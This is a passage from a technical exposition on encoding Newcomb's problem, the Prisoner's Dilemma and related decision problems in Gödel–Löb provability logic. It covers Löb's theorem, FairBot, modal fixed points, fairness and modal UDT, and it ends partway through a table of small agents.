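# Encoding Newcomb-like decision problems in provability logic

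## Newcomb's problem and the logic of provability

Provability logic is ordinary propositional logic with one extra operator, □ ("box"), where □φ means that a fixed system of arithmetic proves φ. Logicians developed it in the 1970s to study what mathematical theories can prove about their own proofs. In the 2010s, researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley used it to express decision problems, in particular problems where the result of a choice depends on someone's prediction of that choice. They encoded a problem as a list of formulas, one for each possible outcome, and the agent as a second list, one for each action. A short calculation then determines what the agent does and what it gets.

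### Choices that someone predicts

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb formulated and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already predicted the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing.

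Nozick's point was that two sensible principles conflict in this problem. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one, so two-boxing dominates. But if the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, a one-boxer can expect $900,000 on average and a two-boxer $101,000. The 90 percent figure comes from *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), which uses it in place of Nozick's vaguer "enormous confidence". Slepnev's *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* makes the predictor perfect, so the only possible results are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

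A problem is Newcomb-like when its outcome depends on a prediction of the choice as well as on the choice itself. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, evaluates an action by what the action causes. Neither program causes the other's move, so the theory treats the probability p that the other cooperates as fixed. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the theory recommends defection. Both programs defect and get 1, although their moves could never have differed and joint cooperation pays 2. A problem can be Newcomb-like even if the predictor is fallible,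 as in Soares and Fallenstein's example of an artificial agent whose programmers predict its moves with 90 percent accuracy.

Many decision theorists think it is rational to defect against one's own copy. Soares and Fallenstein disagree because, in their view, the causal calculation leaves out a logical constraint. The encodings in provability logic follow their approach by building that constraint into the problem.

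### "What if I did otherwise?"

Treating the link between choice and prediction as logical makes it hard to say what an agent would have got by choosing differently. If the agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic world, its code fixes exactly one action, say one-boxing. The statement that it two-boxes is then a mathematical falsehood, and philosophers call the question of what would follow from it a counterpossible. Some counterpossibles seem to have sensible answers, but classical logic does not supply them, because a falsehood implies everything (the principle of explosion). "If the agent two-boxes, it gets $1,000" is true, but so is "if the agent two-boxes, it gets $1 billion", so the agent cannot rank its options by asking which of these conditionals are true.

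If the agent instead runs the world once for each action, it may never reach an answer. The world contains a predictor, and if the predictor works by running the agent, each keeps running the other forever. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out the same infinite regress for two programs that each try to simulate the other before moving.

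Proof offers a way around both obstacles. A finite proof can establish what a program outputs without anyone running the program. Provability is also stricter than truth. A conditional with a false "if" part is always true, but a system of axioms that can't prove the "if" part false may not be able to prove the conditional. An agent can therefore search for an action that provably leads to a good outcome. Modal UDT (for "updateless decision theory") does this, taking the outcomes from best to worst. The remedy is only partial, because when the system proves that the agent will not take some action, explosion returns and every claim about the consequences of that action becomes provable.

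### Peano Arithmetic and the box

The axiom system is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, with a few rules for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus induction. PA is about numbers, so a statement about proofs must be translated into one about numbers before PA can prove or refute it. Gödel numbering makes this possible by assigning a code number to every formula and every proof. The Gödel number of A is written ⌜A⌝. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p codes a correct PA proof of the formula with number x. The provability predicate Prov(x) is the formula "there is a p such that Proof(p, x)", and □A abbreviates Prov(⌜A⌝).

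Code numbers also make self-reference possible. By the diagonal lemma, for every arithmetical property C there is a sentence B such that PA ⊢ B ↔ C(⌜B⌝), where ⊢ means "proves". To build B, start with the formula D(x): "inserting the number x into formula number x gives a sentence with property C". Then insert D's own number into D. The result is B, which ascribes C to the sentence obtained by inserting D's number into D, and that sentence is B itself. Programs can do the same by containing a recipe for reproducing their own source code. Barasz and colleagues call both techniques "quining", a word they take from programmers.

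Quining lets an agent and its world refer to each other without infinite regress. In a small example from Slepnev, the agent gets a bar of chocolate if and only if it answers "yes", and it answers "yes" if and only if PA proves that "yes" leads to chocolate. The definitions of the agent and the world depend on each other, but the circular references occur only inside quoted Gödel numbers, so the diagonal lemma guarantees that there are two sentences satisfying both definitions.

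Gödel–Löb provability logic, GL, keeps the box and discards the numbers. Its formulas consist of propositional variables, ⊤ (true), ⊥ (false), the usual connectives and □. The formula □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and so ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. The axioms and rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out, are few:

| Axiom or rule | Form | Plain reading |
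|---|---|---|
| Tautologies | every formula with the form of a propositional tautology | PA includes ordinary logic |
| Distribution | □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | if PA proves an implication and its "if" part, PA proves its "then" part |
| Löb's axiom | □(□A → A) → □A | if PA proves "A holds if A is provable", PA proves A |
| Modus ponens | from A and A → B, infer B | the ordinary step of deduction |
| Generalization | from a theorem A, infer □A | when there is a proof, PA can confirm that there is one |

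Generalization applies only to theorems. The formula A → □A is not a theorem of GL, since many true statements have no proof.

The principle □A → □□A also follows from the table. Let B be A ∧ □A. Distribution gives □B → □A, so A and □B together imply A ∧ □A, which is B. Hence A → (□B → B) is a theorem, and generalization and distribution turn it into □A → □(□B → B). Löb's axiom then yields □A → □B. Since B implies □A, □B implies □□A, and therefore □A → □□A.

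GL deliberately omits the principle □A → A, "whatever is provable is true", because adding it would make GL inconsistent. The instance □⊥ → ⊥ would be a theorem, so generalization would give □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's axiom would then give □⊥, and modus ponens would give ⊥.

### Löb's theorem

PA does not prove □φ → φ for every φ, even though all of its theorems are true of the natural numbers. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that PA proves this implication only when it also proves φ. That is, if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

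The proof assumes PA ⊢ □φ → φ and uses the diagonal lemma to get a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Every line below is a theorem of PA.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 1 by generalization and distribution.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 2 by distribution.
4. □ψ → □□ψ, because PA can verify its own proofs.
5. □ψ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □ψ → φ, from line 5 and the assumption.
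7. ψ, from line 6, which is the right-hand side of line 1.
8. □ψ, from line 7 by generalization.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

Line 4 is not circular, even though GL derives □A → □□A from Löb's axiom. For PA, the principle can be proved independently of that axiom, and it is one of three conditions on the provability predicate that Löb isolated in the same paper.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case φ = ⊥ of Löb's theorem. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this statement, then PA proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

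Löb's theorem also settles questions about agents. Barasz and colleagues define FairBot, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look self-consistent. Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's definition gives PA ⊢ □φ → φ, so PA ⊢ φ by Löb's theorem, and the two copies reach the better outcome, mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. Two programs that simulated each other instead of searching for proofs would run forever.

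### Adding consistency axioms

FairBot defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects, because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. However, PA cannot prove that FairBot defects. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. Since PA also proves that DefectBot defects, this is equivalent to PA being inconsistent (□⊥). A proof in PA that FairBot defects would therefore prove PA's consistency (¬□⊥), which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem if PA is consistent. The same obstacle appears whenever an agent acts on the lack of a proof and someone else tries to predict that action within PA.

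A slightly stronger system removes it. Let PA+0 be PA, and let PA+(n+1) be PA+n plus the axiom that PA+n is consistent. PA+1 adds ¬□⊥ to PA, and it does prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+n is equivalent to PA with the single axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row. One axiom is enough because each of these statements implies the earlier ones, by □A → □□A. For example, if PA does not prove its own inconsistency (¬□□⊥), then it is consistent (¬□⊥). For n = 0 the axiom is ¬⊥, which adds nothing. All the added axioms are true, so none of these systems proves anything false.

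GL has no separate box for PA+n and does not need one. By the deduction theorem of first-order logic, PA with an extra axiom α proves φ exactly when PA alone proves α → φ. "PA+n proves φ" is therefore the formula

□(¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ).

The same formula shows where the exponents come from. PA+n is inconsistent when it proves ⊥, written □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → ⊥). Since ¬□ⁿ⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to □ⁿ⊥, the whole formula is equivalent to □ⁿ⁺¹⊥. The next consistency axiom is its negation, ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥.

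### Fixed points without quotation

In arithmetic the diagonal lemma produces self-referential sentences, but those sentences are long and opaque. In GL one can usually say what they amount to. Call a formula φ(p) modalized in p if every p in it stands inside a box. The modal fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, states that for every such φ(p) there is a formula H without p such that

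GL ⊢ H ↔ φ(H).

H contains only variables that appear in φ, and algorithms can compute it. If p was the only variable in φ, H is a closed formula, built from ⊤, ⊥, connectives and boxes. *A primer on provability logic*, a forum post from November 2014, gives the version needed for decision problems, which has several unknowns and one equation for each.

If every p in φ(p) is inside a box, the equation p ↔ φ(p) has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. Without this restriction, an equation may have no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or be solved by every sentence, as with p ↔ p. Uniqueness follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves both A ↔ φ(A) and B ↔ φ(B). PA also proves that if A ↔ B is provable, then A and B are interchangeable within any box, so φ(A) ↔ φ(B), and therefore A ↔ B. This means PA proves □(A ↔ B) → (A ↔ B), so by Löb's theorem it proves A ↔ B.

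Three small equations cover much of what happens in practice.

- **p ↔ □p has the solution ⊤.** This is a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 what could be said about such sentences. The equation includes □p → p, so by Löb's theorem PA proves p.
- **p ↔ ¬□p has the solution ¬□⊥.** This is Gödel's sentence, equivalent to its own unprovability, and it turns out to be the statement that PA is consistent. To check it, one needs ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥. If PA proves ¬□⊥, which is □⊥ → ⊥, then Löb's axiom gives □⊥; and if PA proves ⊥, it proves everything, ¬□⊥ included. So □⊥ and □¬□⊥ are equivalent, and so are their negations.
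- **p ↔ □¬p has the solution □⊥.** The equivalence just shown, □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥, is already the required check.

The last of these describes a rudimentary agent. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, cousin_it considers an action a that is taken exactly when PA proves that a leads to an outcome o, written a ↔ □(a → o). If o is ⊥, an outcome that can never happen, then a → ⊥ is the same as ¬a and the equation becomes a ↔ □¬a. The solution is □⊥, which is false because PA is consistent, so the agent does not act, but PA cannot prove that it doesn't. If o is ⊤, the solution is ⊤ and the agent acts.

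Uniqueness carries over from formulas to real programs. Barasz and colleagues show that any two sentences of arithmetic that PA proves to satisfy the same modalized equation are provably equivalent. So one can read an equation off an agent's source code, solve it in GL, and know that PA proves the agent's behaviour equivalent to the solution. For example, two FairBots written in different programming languages satisfy the same equations, so they behave alike.

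### What GL guarantees about PA

A translation of a modal formula into arithmetic replaces each variable with a sentence of arithmetic and each box with the provability predicate. Arithmetical soundness means that if GL proves a formula, PA proves every translation of it. This is routine to check, because each axiom and rule in the table corresponds to a known fact about PA. Löb's axiom, for example, corresponds to Löb's theorem carried out within PA. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved the much harder converse, that if PA proves every translation of a formula, then GL proves the formula. GL therefore proves every general law of provability that its language can express.

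A closed formula has only one translation, so the two theorems together imply that GL proves a closed formula if and only if PA proves its translation. This is useful in practice because an algorithm can decide which formulas GL proves, whereas no algorithm can decide which sentences PA proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the decision problem for GL as PSPACE-complete, meaning that it can be solved using memory polynomial in the length of the formula and is at least as hard as any other problem solvable in polynomial memory. Slepnev lists decidability among the advantages of replacing PA with GL when modelling decisions.

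Some true formulas are still not provable. GL proves neither □⊥ nor ¬□⊥, although ¬□⊥ is true, so an agent whose action is the formula □⊥ does not take that action. An agent's actions depend on which closed formulas are true, which one can work out on a chain of possible worlds. Others can foresee those actions only to the extent that PA, or some PA+n, can prove or refute the formulas.

The guarantees also cover only propositional formulas. V. A. Vardanyan proved in 1986 that if the language includes quantifiers over numbers, the always-provable formulas have no reasonable axiomatization. GL can settle a decision problem only if it can be expressed with finitely many actions, outcomes and boxes.

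## Writing a decision problem as a list of formulas

The encoding began as a computer program. In December 2011 Vladimir Slepnev, who posts online as cousin_it, wrote Newcomb's problem in a few lines of code in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. One program, the universe, plays out the whole situation and returns the agent's winnings. It calls a second program, the agent, which returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. With the names changed and the lines slightly rearranged, the universe looks like this:

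```
def universe():
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return opaque
    return 1000 + opaque
```

The first line of the body contains the prediction, which determines what goes into the opaque box. The next line contains the choice. The predictor is perfect only in the sense that both lines call the same deterministic code, so the prediction and the choice cannot differ.

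### From code to formulas

The program returns numbers, but formulas are built from statements. Gödel numbering lets us express "the agent returns 1" as a sentence of arithmetic. Let a1 be this sentence, a2 the matching sentence for output 2, and m the sentence "the opaque box holds the million". We can then translate the code into formulas line by line.

1. The line that fills the box becomes m ↔ a1.
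2. The one-boxing branch returns the contents of the opaque box, so the agent gets $1,000,000 if a1 ∧ m and $0 if a1 ∧ ¬m.
3. The last line adds $1,000, so the agent gets $1,001,000 if a2 ∧ m and $1,000 if a2 ∧ ¬m.

The first equivalence lets us replace m with a1. Then a1 ∧ m simplifies to a1, and a1 ∧ ¬m simplifies to ⊥. Because the agent returns only one number, a2 ∧ m is also ⊥, and a2 ∧ ¬m simplifies to a2. The agent therefore gets $1,000,000 exactly when it one-boxes and $1,000 exactly when it two-boxes, and it never gets the other two amounts.

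Slepnev's later slides describe the same outcomes with one sentence per box. A means that the agent one-boxes, P that the predictor predicts one-boxing, B1 that the agent gets the $1,000, and B2 that the agent gets the million. The equations are P ↔ A, B1 ↔ ¬A and B2 ↔ P. Each combination of truth values for B1 and B2 is an outcome, so there are again four.

A translation is correct only if PA proves each equivalence from the source code. Suppose the predictor runs its own rewritten copy of the agent instead of calling the original. If PA proves that the two programs return the same number, the first line still becomes m ↔ a1. If the copy always agrees with the original but PA can't prove it, the encoding needs a separate formula for the copy's output. Abram Demski, commenting on a 2014 post by cousin_it, counted the first case as an advantage of the approach, because the agent doesn't need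 to be told where its copies are. Any provably equivalent program counts as one.

### Universes, agents and problems

Under the same post, Benja Fallenstein, one of the authors of *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed treating decision problems in general as sets of formulas. The full definitions rest on one property of lists. A list φ1, …, φn is provably exclusive and exhaustive if GL proves that exactly one of its members is true. For a list of two, the condition is

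GL ⊢ (φ1 ∧ ¬φ2) ∨ (¬φ1 ∧ φ2).

GL must prove that exactly one formula in the list is true, which is a stronger requirement than exactly one being true. The list (□⊥, ¬□⊥) meets it, even though PA cannot prove either member. The list (⊤, □⊥) fails because, although exactly one of its members is true since PA is consistent, a proof of this would also prove ¬□⊥, which PA cannot prove. Someone reasoning in PA about the second list therefore could not rule out that both outcomes happen at once.

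A modal universe is a list O1, …, Ok of closed formulas with this property, where Oi means that the i-th outcome occurs. A modal agent is a list A1, …, Am of closed formulas with the same property, where Ai means that the agent takes its i-th action. Closed formulas contain no variables, so each list describes one particular world or agent. A modal decision problem is a list P1(a1, …, am), …, Pn(a1, …, am) of formulas whose variables stand for the agent's actions. Substituting an agent's formulas for these variables yields a modal universe.

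The word "agent" can mislead here. In the work of Barasz and colleagues, a modal agent is a program like FairBot that responds to any opponent, and its formula has variables, all inside boxes. It is therefore more like a general method for choosing than a fixed list of closed formulas. Fallenstein warned in *on notation for modal udt* that notation too close to that of Barasz and colleagues would cause confusion.

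If a1 and a2 could both be true, the list (⊥, a1, a2, ⊥) would not be exclusive. The list therefore only needs to be exclusive when exactly one action variable is true, a condition every modal agent satisfies. With two actions, we can avoid this assumption by writing ¬a1 for a2 throughout.

The next step is to rank the outcomes by the agent's preferences and group them into levels. The first level, U1, is the disjunction of the outcomes the agent likes best. If O2 and O3 are tied for first place, for example, then U1 = O2 ∨ O3. U2 is the disjunction of the second-best outcomes, and so on. Exactly one outcome occurs and each belongs to exactly one level, so the levels again form a provably exclusive and exhaustive list. From here on, the levels can be used in place of the outcomes.

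This step keeps only the order of the payoffs. The levels show that $1,001,000 ranks above $1,000,000 and that $1,000,000 ranks above $1,000, but not that the second gap is much larger than the first. A version of Newcomb's problem played for cents has the same encoding if its four payoffs come in the same order.

### Newcomb's problem with two predictors

The four payoffs give four levels. The code above describes a simulating predictor, which runs the agent. A proving predictor instead puts the million in the box if and only if PA proves that the agent will one-box. The program describes a proving predictor if its first line is changed to test whether "agent() == 1" is provable. No ordinary program can carry out that test in every case, but Slepnev's universe may consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers such questions. The first equivalence becomes m ↔ □a1, and the other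 lines stay the same.

| Level | Payoff | Simulating predictor | Proving predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,001,000 | ⊥ | a2 ∧ □a1 |
| 2 | $1,000,000 | a1 | a1 ∧ □a1 |
| 3 | $1,000 | a2 | a2 ∧ ¬□a1 |
| 4 | $0 | ⊥ | a1 ∧ ¬□a1 |

The formulas in each column are mutually exclusive and exhaustive. In the simulating column, one-boxing makes P2 true and the rest false, and two-boxing does the same for P3. In the proving column, we can treat □a1 as a single statement. Combining its two possible truth values with the two actions gives four cases, and each formula in the column describes one of them. This check uses only propositional logic, so it can be done in GL.

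No agent gets the $1,001,000 in the top row against either predictor, but the reasons differ. Against the simulating predictor, this outcome is logically impossible. Against the proving predictor, it never happens because PA proves only true things, so an agent that PA proves to one-box does one-box. But GL does not refute a2 ∧ □a1 for every agent. Consider an agent that one-boxes if PA is consistent and two-boxes otherwise, so that A1 = ¬□⊥ and A2 = □⊥. For this agent □A1 is □¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥, so the top formula becomes □⊥ ∧ □⊥, or simply □⊥. That formula is false, but PA can't prove that it is false. This difference matters for an agent that looks for proofs about its own prospects. Modal UDT one-boxes against the simulating predictor but has much more trouble with the proving predictor.

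Both columns also describe versions of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Let a1 be cooperation and a2 defection. If the opponent is a copy of the agent, defecting against a cooperator (payoff 3) is impossible, mutual cooperation (2) is equivalent to a1, mutual defection (1) is equivalent to a2, and cooperating against a defector (0) is impossible. These are the four formulas of the simulating column. If the opponent is FairBot, its search for a proof of cooperation replaces the prediction, and the four payoffs give the proving column. Playing a copy of oneself is therefore the same modal decision problem as facing a simulating predictor, and playing FairBot is the same problem as facing a proving one, so any result about one member of a pair holds for the other.

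Changing an agent's preferences, but not the world, can make a problem much simpler. Suppose an agent wants the million in the opaque box and doesn't care about the extra $1,000. Levels 1 and 2 then merge, as do levels 3 and 4. The new list is (a1, a2) against the simulating predictor and (□a1, ¬□a1) against the proving predictor. Against the proving predictor, the outcome now depends only on whether PA can prove that the agent will one-box, not on the agent's actual choice.

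### Inside or outside the box

The main choice in encoding a problem is whether to put the agent's action inside the provability operator □. Without the operator, a1 means that the agent in fact one-boxes, and the universe can depend on that fact however hard it is to prove. If the formula uses □a1 instead, the universe depends only on whether PA can prove that the agent one-boxes. A problem can use both, as the proving column does, where the payout depends on what the agent actually does and the prediction depends on what is provable.

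Fallenstein's proposal lets an agent refer to outcomes only inside boxes, but puts no such restriction on the decision problem. A universe can run the agent without trouble, but if the agent also ran its universe, the infinite regress would return.

Ordinary descriptions of Newcomb's problem don't settle which formula should represent the predictor. "The predictor fills the box if and only if it predicted one-boxing" describes both the simulating predictor and the proving predictor. It also describes a third, generous predictor, which fills the box unless PA proves that the agent will two-box (m ↔ ¬□a2). The generous and proving predictors both search for proofs in PA, and they differ only in how they treat an agent when PA proves neither that it will one-box nor that it will two-box. Four simple agents show how much the choice of predictor matters.

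| Agent (A1, A2) | What it does | Simulating | Proving | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (⊤, ⊥) | one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| (¬□⊥, □⊥) | one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| (⊥, ⊤) | two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| (□⊥, ¬□⊥) | two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The second agent one-boxes because PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, so the proving predictor finds no proof that the agent one-boxes and leaves the box empty. The fourth agent two-boxes for the same reason. The generous predictor finds no proof that the agent two-boxes, so it fills the box, and the agent gets $1,001,000, which no agent could get in either of the other encodings.

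A stronger predictor would not make this mistake. One that works in PA+1 puts the million in the box if □(¬□⊥ → a1) holds. For the second agent this is □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is true, so the agent gets its $1,000,000. The encoding therefore has to specify which system the predictor uses and what the predictor does when it finds no proof, but only if the action appears inside a □.

### Fair problems

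Two agents in the table both one-box and yet get different amounts from the proving predictor. The definition of fairness excludes such problems. A decision problem is fair, or provably extensional, if agents that take the same action provably get the same outcome:

GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

Here a and b are the lists of two agents' action variables. The formula a ↔ b abbreviates (a1 ↔ b1) ∧ … ∧ (am ↔ bm), and P(a) ↔ P(b) abbreviates the corresponding statement about the outcomes. The condition formalizes the idea that an agent's reward should depend on what it does, regardless of the code that produced its actions.

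Every problem with all its action variables outside boxes is fair. To prove this, we assume a ↔ b and compare a formula Pi(a) with Pi(b), starting from the smallest parts. Each variable in Pi(a) has the same truth value as the corresponding variable in Pi(b), by assumption. Each boxed part of Pi(a) contains no action variables, so it is identical in Pi(b). The truth value of a formula built with ¬, ∧, ∨ and → depends only on the truth values of its parts, so Pi(a) and Pi(b) agree. Since this proof treats each boxed part as a single unit, the fairness condition has the form of a propositional tautology, and GL proves all propositional tautologies. Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor is therefore fair.

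The argument breaks down if a variable stands inside a box, though it is easy to think otherwise. GL does allow a kind of substitution there: if GL proves that two formulas are equivalent, either can replace the other anywhere, including within boxes. Fairness asks for more, because it requires GL to prove a conditional whose "if" part may be true without being provable. Fallenstein's counterexample uses the formula □a, with ⊤ in the slot for one agent and ¬□⊥ for the other. If □a were fair, GL would prove

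(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥).

The left side reduces to ¬□⊥. On the right, □⊤ is a theorem, so the right side reduces to □¬□⊥. The whole formula is then ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, which means "if PA is consistent, then PA proves that it is consistent". This is false by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and GL proves no falsehoods, so GL does not prove it. The first two agents in the table are this counterexample applied to Newcomb's problem.

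"Fair" is a technical term here. A problem with a proving predictor is unfair in the sense that one-boxing has no single payoff. The predictor does not cheat, and one could well argue that it rewards a sensible trait, that of being an agent whose good behaviour others can verify.

To find what action i is worth in a fair problem, we insert into the slots the agent that has ⊤ in place i and ⊥ everywhere else. For the simulating predictor, (⊤, ⊥) leads to level 2 and (⊥, ⊤) to level 3. By fairness, every other one-boxer also gets level 2 and every other two-boxer level 3. Each inserted agent really takes its action, so this comparison avoids asking what would follow if a deterministic agent did something it does not do. *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes asking whether another agent would have done better from asking, in the middle of a decision, what would happen if one acted otherwise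 oneself. The agent still faces the second question.

Fairness doesn't guarantee that the answer is easy to find. Suppose a prize lies behind door 1 if PA is consistent and behind door 2 if it is not. With a1 and a2 for the two doors, the winning level is

P1 = (a1 ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (a2 ∧ □⊥),

and P2 is its negation. No action variable stands inside a box, so the problem is fair, and door 1 wins. But PA can't prove that door 1 wins. Earlier writing on these agents used "fair" in a narrower sense that would exclude this case. cousin_it called a problem fair when every action implies some outcome and the agent can prove the implication. By that standard the two doors are unfair, since PA leaves open which outcome follows from which door. Provable extensionality separates the problem's treatment of agents from the strength of the agent's axioms.

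### Chance, observations and endless outcomes

Formulas of GL are true or false, so the format can't directly express a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time. In the comments on cousin_it's post, Demski suggested getting around this by letting each outcome stand for an expected value. Against a simulating predictor with accuracy q, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The two are equal at q = 50.05 percent. For any higher q the encoding is (a1, a2), and for any lower q it is (a2, a1).

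The same averaging works for a proving predictor that acts against its own finding one time in ten. The four formulas of the proving column are then worth, from the top, $901,000, $900,000, $101,000 and $100,000. Their order is unchanged, so the noisy problem has the same encoding as the noiseless one. The encoder calculates the averages beforehand, so the formulas contain no probabilities.

Slepnev treats a harder case, the absent-minded driver, adapted from a 1997 problem by Piccione and Rubinstein. To get home, a driver must go straight on at one intersection and turn off at the next, but the two look identical and the driver can't remember which one this is. At each intersection the driver sees the result of a coin flip. An action must therefore specify what to do for both results, which gives four possible plans: always continue, continue only on heads, continue only on tails, and never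 continue. The two flips can fall in four equally likely ways. Continuing only on heads gets the driver home in one of them, heads then tails, and continuing only on tails works for tails then heads. The other two plans never work. Ranking outcomes by the number of successful cases puts "continue only on heads or continue only on tails" on the higher level and the remaining plans on the lower.

Problems with observations fit the same format, with plans in place of single moves. A plan assigns a move to each possible observation. Each plan needs its own variable, so the encoding can become large: two moves and ten possible observations give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans.

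All of this assumes that the encoder can calculate and rank the expected values. Demski noted that the exact values usually can't be calculated in complicated situations, and proposed that the agent look for provable lower bounds instead. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a post from January 2012, gives a more basic reason to use lower bounds. If payoffs can be arbitrary real numbers, no general method decides whether two of them are equal, even with a halting oracle, and which of two payoffs is larger may depend on what the agent does. The post's agent therefore looks for proofs that an action yields at least u, where u is a fraction. In a list of formulas, the nearest equivalent is to sort payoffs into finitely many bands, such as "at least $900,000" and "at least $100,000 but less than $900,000". The agent is then indifferent between payoffs within a band,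 and narrower bands make the list longer.

If a game's payoff can be any whole number and the agent cares about every difference, no finite list of bands is fine enough. Demski's own example was an agent that is uncertain which of all possible programs is its universe. There are then infinitely many possible expected values, so the methods of provability logic no longer apply. Such an agent has to search for proofs for a limited time and take the action with the highest value it has proved.

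## The agent as a proof search, and the fixed point that joins it to its problem

A modal decision theory is a method of choosing that works on more than one decision problem, so it needs slots for the outcomes of whatever problem it faces, just as a problem has slots for the agent's actions. It is a list of formulas T1(u1, …, un), …, Tm(u1, …, un), one per action, whose variables stand for the outcome levels. The agent takes its i-th action exactly when Ti is true. GL must prove that exactly one formula in the list is true, and every uj must occur inside a box. Fallenstein sketched the definition in a comment on cousin_it's 2014 post.

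### Why the agent only reasons about its world

Without the boxes, the conditions defining the agent and its problem can contradict each other. Suppose T1 is ¬u1 and T2 is u1, so that the agent takes action 1 exactly when the best outcome does not occur. Suppose also that the best outcome occurs exactly when the agent takes action 1, so that u1 ↔ a1. Together, these conditions give a1 ↔ ¬a1, which no sentence satisfies. The corresponding programs would run each other forever.

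We can put the outcome back inside a box by setting T1 = □¬u1 and T2 = ¬□¬u1. The agent is still perverse, since it takes action 1 if PA proves that the best outcome will not occur, but it now has a definite action. The equation becomes a1 ↔ □¬a1, whose solution is □⊥. Since □⊥ is false, the agent takes action 2.

The loop runs through both the agent and the world, so a box anywhere along it is enough to prevent a contradiction. If an agent wants only the million and faces the proving predictor, its problem is (□a1, ¬□a1), which already contains boxes, so even the rule T1 = u1 gives a solvable equation, a1 ↔ □a1. But a decision theory has to work on every problem, including those where the predictor runs the agent, so it can't rely on the problem containing boxes.

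### Two lists become one set of equations

Let T be any modal decision theory and P any modal decision problem with the same number of actions and the same number of levels as T. We can derive an action and an outcome from these two lists in five steps.

1. The problem says how outcomes depend on actions: uj ↔ Pj(a1, …, am), for each level j.
2. The decision theory says how actions depend on what is provable about outcomes: ai ↔ Ti(u1, …, un), for each action i.
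3. Replacing each uj in step 2 with the formula from step 1 leaves m equations in m unknowns, ai ↔ Ti(P1(a), …, Pn(a)).
4. The fixed-point theorem supplies closed formulas A1, …, Am that solve them, so GL ⊢ Ai ↔ Ti(P(A)).
5. Inserting these formulas into the problem gives the universe: Uj = Pj(A).

The theorem applies in step 4 only if every action variable is inside a box. The problem itself may contain unboxed action variables, as Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor does. The condition still holds because each uj is inside a box in Ti, so the formula that replaces it is too.

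A comment under *A primer on provability logic* proves the theorem for several unknowns by a method like solving simultaneous equations in school algebra. One solves the first equation for a1 in terms of the other unknowns, substitutes the result into the second equation, solves that for a2, and so on. The procedure always ends, so a computer can carry it out.

The result is a proper modal agent. GL proves that exactly one of the Ti is true whatever formulas fill their slots, so it also proves that exactly one of the Ai is true. It follows that exactly one of the Uj is true, which makes the list U a modal universe.

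The solution to the equations is unique up to provable equivalence. If formulas B1, …, Bm also solve them, then GL proves Ai ↔ Bi for every i. Since provably equivalent formulas are interchangeable, GL also proves Pj(A) ↔ Pj(B) for every j. A decision theory therefore takes one definite action on each problem and reaches one definite level.

This holds for unfair problems too. The proving predictor pays some one-boxers more than others, but only when PA cannot prove that they act alike. Two solutions of the same equations provably act alike, so the predictor must pay them the same amount.

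### Four small agents

The small agent from cousin_it's post, A ↔ □(A → O), acts exactly when PA proves that acting leads to O. The outcome O can be fixed (⊤ or ⊥), or it can depend on A, as in the last two rows of the table.

| Outcome O | The equation reduces to | Solution | Does the agent act? | Does O occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | A ↔ □⊤ | ⊤ | yes | yes |
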